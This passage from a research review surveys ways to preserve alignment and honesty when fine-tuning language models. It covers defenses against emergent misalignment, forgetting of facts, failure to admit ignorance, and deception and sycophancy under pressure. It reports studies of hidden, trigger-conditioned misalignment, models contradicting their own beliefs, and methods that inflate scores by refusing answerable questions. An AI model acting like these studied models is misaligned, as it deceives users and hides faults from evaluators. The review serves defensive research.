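| Interleaving, parent-written | 0.8% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% | 14.5% | 23.4% |
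| Interleaving, selected | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

(The paper's main table lists parent-written results that match a run with 20% added data. The figures here are from the 5% run, so that all three kinds of interleaving use the same amount.)

Parent-written answers worked about as well as the public dataset's own answers and led to fewer incoherent replies. The improvement in coherence was larger in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training on bad legal advice, 7.6% of its answers were incoherent with ordinary interleaving and 1.7% with parent-written answers. The rates of misaligned answers were similar, at 3.2% and 3.8%. A deployer who has only the parent should therefore be able to use its answers to any list of harmless requests. Selected interleaving did better in the smaller model, but the deployer would first have to train several misaligned models to choose the examples.

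Feature matching had no clear effect, although it closely resembles Learning without Forgetting, which worked well for Alssum and colleagues. The penalty was most likely too weak. Kaczér and colleagues tried strengths from 0.01 to 1.0, and none changed the results much. A stronger penalty might have worked, so this result is weak evidence against the method.

The effect of the KL penalty, by contrast, depended heavily on its strength, λ. For legal advice, the rate of misaligned answers was 18.4% at λ = 0.03, about 3% at 0.1 and almost zero at 0.3.

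Interleaving left the model giving bad legal advice as often as before, while the KL penalty reduced it by more than half (last column of the table). Kaczér and colleagues count this against the KL penalty because they take the view of a company that sells fine-tuning and wants customers to get the behavior they trained for. A deployer who trained on bad legal data by accident would prefer the KL penalty's result.

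Every figure in the table comes from a single training run, and another table in the paper gives 2.96% instead of 2.21% for the KL penalty after legal training, so differences of about a percentage point between methods may be noise. The gap between 25% and 2% is far too large to be noise, but it could still depend on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Misaligned models also seemed to recover quickly with a little good data, but this effect largely disappeared when the paper controlled for answer length. Interleaving's apparent benefit could also be an effect of length if the added answers are longer or shorter than the bad advice.

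### Harmless tasks that a KL penalty can block

To test whether the defenses prevent models from learning unusual tasks, Kaczér and colleagues wrote arithmetic problems in which the operators have new meanings. In one version, plus and times are swapped, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Ordinary training raised accuracy on this version from zero to 30.0%, but with the KL penalty it stayed at zero. The KL penalty also blocked learning on two other sets of redefined operators, while interleaving and feature matching did not block learning. On problems with the normal meanings, the KL penalty did not hurt performance.

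The completeness of the failure is puzzling. Suppose the parent is certain that 4 + 2 is 6, and training asks for 8. If the new model gives 8 a probability of p and 6 the rest, the loss with a penalty of KL(parent‖new) is

−ln p − λ ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 0.1, that is 91%, so a fully trained model should still answer 8. Perhaps the penalty slows learning so much that one pass over the data isn't enough, or perhaps the training program weights it more heavily than the formula suggests. A deployer who runs into this problem could try a smaller λ or longer training before giving up on the method.

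The KL penalty did not hinder learning on a more realistic task. The researchers trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, by extracting phrases from a passage. Accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% with ordinary training and to 44.6% with the KL penalty. Each answer appeared in the passage, so the parent model probably gave the right words a reasonable probability from the start. In redefined arithmetic, the parent gives the required answers almost no probability.

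With reinforcement learning on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 90.7% without a penalty and 87.7% with λ = 0.1, averaged over three runs. At λ = 1, it scored 61.3%, below the 66.3% it had before training.

### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Interleaving may hide some misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers, with at least three runs per mixture. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual open-ended questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. With 20% insecure code, the rate under this instruction was still 22.3%.

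The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues point out that the interleaving defenses of Kaczér and colleagues are a form of data mixing, so the low rates in the table above may have the same weakness. The models still gave bad answers to legal questions, which is consistent with this. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so it isn't clear whether one would leave the same hidden behavior. After using any of these defenses, a deployer should ask the open-ended questions again in the format of the task data and on its subjects.

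Training on good data afterward did better than mixing it in. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat examples, a GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions with the Python instruction. That is about ten times its rate without the instruction, but far below the rates for the mixtures.

### Why the two sets of scores can't be pooled

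In both comparisons, adding examples equal to about 5% of the task data gave strong protection with little loss in task performance, while penalties computed on the task data were less predictable. Learning without Forgetting failed when 20% of the data was harmful, feature matching had no effect, and the KL penalty blocked learning on one kind of task.

The two teams added very different examples, however. Alssum and colleagues stored refusals of harmful requests, while Kaczér and colleagues added helpful answers to harmless requests and removed refusals from their best version because the refusals made the models less coherent. There is no reason to assume that either set would work in place of the other.

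The scores also measure different behaviors. Learning without Forgetting's 2.7% is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, while the KL penalty's 2.2% is the share of harmless questions that got a misaligned answer. Betley and colleagues compared the two kinds of damage directly. They found that models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit harmful requests, and that models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A model could therefore score well on one test and very badly on the other.

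Truthfulness can also change separately from alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which fine-tuning made a model misaligned or less truthful, and only five showed both.

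## Keeping a model honest

Researchers designed most of these methods to preserve refusal, and a refusal test is a poor measure of honesty. Suppose a parent model correctly answers that Milan is in Italy and, when asked about an invented town called Bergadena, answers that it has never heard of it. Fine-tuning could damage this behavior in three ways.

| Loss | Example after fine-tuning | How to test for it |
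|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a fact | The model now believes that Milan is in Greece | Ask questions the parent answered correctly |
| No longer admitting ignorance | It names a country for Bergadena | Mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones |
| Stating what it represents as false | It agrees with a user who puts Milan in Greece, but answers "Italy" when asked neutrally | Ask the same question with and without pressure |

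A model that has forgotten a fact may be sincere when it gets the answer wrong, so forgetting isn't strictly dishonesty. But the user sees a confident false statement whether the model has forgotten a fact, fails to admit ignorance, or says something false under pressure. Researchers have tested remedies for the first two problems. For the third, they have measured the damage, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of a remedy that needs only the parent model.

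### Forgetting old facts while learning new ones

To measure forgetting, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, first tested what a model knew. They asked each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was consistently right and unknown if it was never right. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts held out from training.

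The model learned the question-and-answer format in the first pass or two. Its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. A copy trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%, so learning new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the loss. Accuracy fell further on facts the model had known less reliably, from about 64% to 43%, so a deployer who tests only well-known facts will underestimate the damage.

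Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation, using a KL penalty on the training data. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts alone and froze a copy. This copy, rather than the original model, served as the teacher while they continued training on both known and new facts. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training.

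The model learned new facts more slowly with the untouched parent as its teacher, and its held-out accuracy was lower than with any other teacher tested, perhaps because the penalty made the answer format harder to learn. Copies frozen after more than one pass protected old facts less well than a copy frozen after one. A deployer can build the right teacher from the task data by finding the questions that the parent already answers reliably and training on those first.

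A student can learn new facts even when a penalty pulls it toward a teacher that hasn't learned them. Suppose the correct answer for a new town is Greece, and the teacher gives Italy 40%, Spain 30%, Greece 10% and all other countries 20%. If the task loss and the penalty have equal weight, and we ignore a temperature setting that Kaplan and colleagues also used, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives Greece 55%, Italy 20%, Spain 15% and the rest 10%. Greece is now the top answer, and the other countries keep their old proportions relative to one another.

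Those proportions among the likely answers seem to protect old facts. In a test with invented place names, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens cut forgetting from about 10 points to 3, matching the full penalty. A penalty on 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting.

Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. Kaplan and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data, so they estimated EWC's Fisher values on a sample of the known facts. The table shows each method's results at its best setting.

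| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay (shrinks all weights toward zero) | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| Squared penalty toward an early copy | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| EWC | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| Self-distillation | 0.908 | 0.934 |

A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 0.869, but the model learned only 44% of the new facts. EWC might do better with Fisher values from a wider range of facts, since a sample of known facts can miss weights that matter for other facts. Self-distillation also worked in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. These models scored 2 to 3 points lower with self-distillation than with training on known facts alone, and 11 to 12 points lower with ordinary training.

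### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries to find out why new facts displace old ones. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a recombined name with pieces of an identifier. Before any training, they measured how closely the model's internal states for each kind of name resembled those for real cities.

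| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Recombined, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After a million new facts, forgetting reached about 39 points with recombined names and about 4 with random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple shortage of storage space can't explain the difference. A general habit of guessing can't explain it either, because the training equally rewarded answering in both cases.

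Kaplan and colleagues explain the result by treating the model as a memory that links an internal state for each place, its key, to a country. To a first approximation, training on a new place changes the scores for an old place by

(the push toward the new answer) × (the overlap between the two keys).

Suppose training raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 3 relative to Italy's. If the overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan also rises by 2.1 relative to Italy's. If Italy had led by only 2 for Milan, the model will now answer that Milan is in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece would gain 0.3 and the answer wouldn't change. That would explain why a KL penalty, which acts directly on these scores, protected old facts better than a squared penalty on the weights.

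One comparison doesn't fit this account well. The pushes from many new facts point toward different countries and partly cancel, so the total disturbance should grow with the overlap times the square root of the number of facts. If the similarities in the table are used as overlaps, a million random identifiers should cause about six times as much disturbance as 10,000 recombined names, but they caused less than half as much forgetting. Perhaps much of the 0.45 similarity comes from something that all inputs share and that doesn't interfere.

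If the account is broadly right, a deployer should worry most about new facts about subjects that resemble things the model already knows. For example, teaching a model about new medicines with typical drug names would be riskier than teaching it about numbered spare parts.

### When the model doesn't need new facts

Many deployers want to teach a model a new format or style, not new facts, and they can prevent forgetting by making facts hard for the model to learn. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model learned the answer format and scored 0.931 on held-out facts, while learning only 1% of the new facts.

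This didn't carry over directly to the 7B and 8B models. Training all their attention weights still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix. A deployer with a larger model should check how many new facts it has learned, since forgetting closely followed that number whichever weights the researchers trained.

They also tested both remedies on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which contain facts only incidentally. For 200 instructions, a judge model compared the answers with reference answers.

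| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Held-out facts, end of training | Answers the judge preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary training | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The factual test had only 229 questions, so the differences are 2 to 15 answers. Ordinary training had also reached 86.9% after three passes before declining, so stopping there would have kept as many facts as either remedy.

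### Whether fine-tuned models still recognize what they don't know

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a model can still recognize what it doesn't know after fine-tuning, but is less able to say so. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, it became much more likely to invent answers.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal states, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model. Probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning had hardly changed how the model represented this distinction. When they trained the damaged model on examples of saying "I don't know", its honesty score recovered substantially within 60 updates.

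This resembles the finding that a model can still recognize harm after it stops refusing, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The unanswerable questions in this test rest on false premises, so a probe might detect that a question is odd without measuring what the model knows. Sixty updates may also be enough to teach a model to say "I don't know" to almost anything, and the paper's own comparison suggests that this happens.

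### A score that rewards refusing everything

The comparison uses five tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, with two scores for each. The first is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions the model refused). The second is the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions.

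If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses every one has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. Its gap is zero. More generally, if the model refuses a share r of the unanswerable questions and f of the answerable ones,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f).

The two reported numbers are therefore enough to estimate both refusal rates. The table shows results for questions about nonexistent concepts after training on HotpotQA. The last two columns are estimates that assume an even split of questions.

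| Method | F1 | Gap | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 35.46 | 13.78 | 24% | 10% |
| Rehearsal | 67.01 | 1.35 | 100% | 99% |
| "I don't know" training afterward | 68.28 | 8.94 | 98% | 89% |
| Neuron restoration | 71.90 | 35.80 | 82% | 46% |

Rehearsal mixes "I don't know" examples into the task data, so it is a form of replay. The model's F1 score rose from 35.46 to 67.01, but it had almost stopped telling the two kinds of question apart. It still answered 29.15% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 30.65% before. It may have learned to answer questions that resembled the task data and refuse the rest.

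### Restoring the neurons that express ignorance

Neuron restoration is Shi and colleagues' own method. It needs the parent's weights, 128 honesty examples and 128 task examples. The honesty examples can come from questions with known answers, once the deployer has checked which ones the model gets wrong. The method has five steps:

1. For each neuron, average the squared gradients on the honesty examples (s_honesty) and on the task examples (s_task).
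2. Rank the neurons in each layer by s_honesty × ln(s_honesty / s_task) and keep the top half. A neuron with values of 4 and 1 scores 5.5. One with values of 8 and 8 scores zero, because the task needs it just as much.
3. Choose the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved these neurons the most.
4. Return the chosen neurons, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their values in the parent.
5. Adjust the restored neurons so that each layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the parent's, since the other neurons have changed around them.

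Averaged over the five tests, the gap in refusal rates rose from 31.1 points to 42.6, and task accuracy fell only from 30.65% to 30.30%. Much of the increase in the gap depended on step 5. Without it, the gap was 33.1 points, hardly better than with no repair. Restoring random neurons and then adjusting them gave a gap of 36.3 points.

The repair helped less on questions with false premises, where the gap shrank from 23.3 points to 17.6. The estimates above also imply that the repaired model refused nearly half of the answerable questions about concepts. The main comparison leaves out the parent model, so it isn't clear whether the parent refused as many.

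### Training only on claims the model knows

A deployer can also try to prevent the damage by removing from the training answers any facts the model doesn't already know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Training on an unfamiliar fact teaches the model that fact, but also teaches it to answer confidently without a basis.

Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each one. The model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to no more than two contradict it. A stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

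The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 examples and asked it to write 500 short biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia. They compared Recall Rewrite with FLAME, an earlier method that trains the model on its own answers, and with a version that first removes the claims Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Training answers | Claims supported | Number of supported claims | Biographies refused |
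|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The model's own (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| The model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the model more reliable mainly by making it more cautious. The model refused to write half of the biographies and made about half as many correct claims. In the test on nonexistent concepts, it refused 66% of the unanswerable questions, up from 44%. Its precision implies that it also refused about 27% of the answerable ones, up from 12%. The gap between the two refusal rates grew from 32 points to 40. On false-premise questions, the gap narrowed slightly, as it did with neuron restoration.

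In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims but kept the number of refusals in the training data at 302. The model refused 214 biographies when all the factual claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. Refusal examples seem to have had little effect when the other answers required facts the model lacked. A deployer who adds "I don't know" examples to task data full of new facts may well get few refusals too.

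Becker and colleagues started from base models and used GPT-5 mini for everything except answering the questions, so a deployer with only an aligned parent model would have to adapt the method. The method also can't help when the purpose of the fine-tuning is to teach the new facts. In that case, self-distillation is the better-tested choice.

### Why a confidently wrong parent is a poor teacher

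FLAME failed because the model's own answers contain false claims, and training on them reinforces the errors. This problem is easier to handle in refusal replay, because a guard model can recognize an unsafe answer without obscure factual knowledge, and the parent will usually refuse when instructed to. Instructing the parent to admit uncertainty helps much less when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

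Suppose the parent gives Sydney a 90% probability of being the capital of Australia and Canberra 10%. If the deployer trains on the correct answer with an equally weighted KL penalty toward the parent, the combined loss is lowest at 55% Canberra and 45% Sydney. If the deployer replays the parent's own answers, most of the examples will say Sydney. Sampling several answers and keeping the consistent ones won't help, because the parent is consistently wrong. Recall Rewrite would delete the claim about Canberra because the parent doesn't know it, which avoids a confusing example but leaves the false belief in place.

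A student that copies this parent is still honest in the narrow sense, since it states what it believes. Making it truthful takes an outside source of answers. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (2024) trained models to identify unanswerable questions, using the model's own answer when it was correct and the reference answer when it wasn't. The resulting models did better at this task on other datasets than ordinarily trained ones, and they kept their general knowledge and mathematical ability. But they were learning the task as a new skill, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would preserve that skill during unrelated training.

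### False statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its answers to neutral questions. In one example, a model with information about harmful substances in a product tells customers that the product is healthy.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this benchmark to test models fine-tuned on a cleaned version of Alpaca mixed with bad medical advice. When the bad advice made up 1% of the data, the honesty score fell by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, relative to the original models. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge didn't fall systematically, so ordinary capability tests would have missed the change.

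Harmless data had no such effect. The drops in honesty were larger when measured against copies trained only on clean Alpaca, at more than 30% for Qwen with 1% bad advice and about 40% for Llama with 2%. The clean data therefore seems to have made both models more honest under pressure, although Alpaca has repeatedly weakened refusal in other experiments.

Hu and colleagues also used DeceptionBench, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning. After clean training, the overall deception rate fell slightly, from 26.9% to 25.7% in Llama and from 21.7% to 18.9% in Qwen. Llama's rate on the sycophancy questions doubled, from 14.0% to 27.9%, but the percentages fit a set of only about 43 questions, so the increase is six answers. The paper lists Qwen's sycophancy rate as 69.76% before training and 6.98% after, but the overall rate adds up only if the first figure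 was also 6.98%, so the decimal point was probably misplaced.

Deployers who train on user ratings also risk making a model more deceptive if some of those users are biased. Hu and colleagues simulated a therapy assistant that learned from conversations its users rated highly. The deception rate rose slightly, from 27.9% when none of the simulated users had biased views to 30.5% when 10% did. It reached 36.5% when all of them did.

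### Agreement with users

The clearest evidence that harmless task data can increase sycophancy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbots' answers from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the result, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 points on average. They rose by 11 points when the user also stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking for the capital of France.

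The 7.4-point increase in errors could reflect forgotten facts as well as dishonesty. The further increase when users state a false belief is better evidence of sycophancy, though the study didn't separately check what each model believed. Copies of three of the models were also trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These copies had error rates from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the original models, so the warm style probably caused the increase.

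The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a deployer building a friendly customer-service assistant could run a full refusal test and see nothing wrong. The reverse can also happen. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct advice, while training on prudent financial advice didn't change a separate measure of self-interest.

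Keeping a model close to its parent won't remove any sycophancy the parent has. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families at each stage of training. The final models sided with a user's stated opinion 92% to 94% of the time. Most of this sycophancy was present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on human preferences. In SmolLM3, for example, agreement rose from 71% in the base model to 92% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed there.

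It is less clear when in training models learn to abandon correct answers. Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned them more often than fine-tuned models when a user objected. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that dropping a stated answer was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Base models often answer inconsistently, so some of the switches that Yang and colleagues counted may have had little to do with the user's objection. An evaluator can check for this by repeating the question without an objection and counting how often the answer changes.

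The parent could still be a useful teacher if the deployer asks it the question neutrally, leaving out the user's false belief. The student would see that belief, and training would move its answer toward the parent's. This is the same idea as training on refusals given under instruction, but no published work seems to have tested it for preserving honesty during fine-tuning.

### Testing refusal replay for honesty

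No published replay method for refusal seems to have been tested separately for all three losses. Fang and colleagues measured only harmful responses and task accuracy for GR-SAP. SafeAnchor, which also uses some replay, included TruthfulQA only as part of its combined score.

There is little reason to expect refusal replay to also preserve honesty. Its examples teach the model to decline requests because they are harmful, but admitting ignorance depends on whether the model can answer correctly. The examples don't give the model facts to retain or show it how to respond when a user insists on something false.

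Refusal replay might appear to help when it doesn't. If it made the model decline more requests of every kind, the F1 score on unanswerable questions could rise as it did with rehearsal. A deployer who tests for this should report refusal rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, in both the parent and the fine-tuned model.
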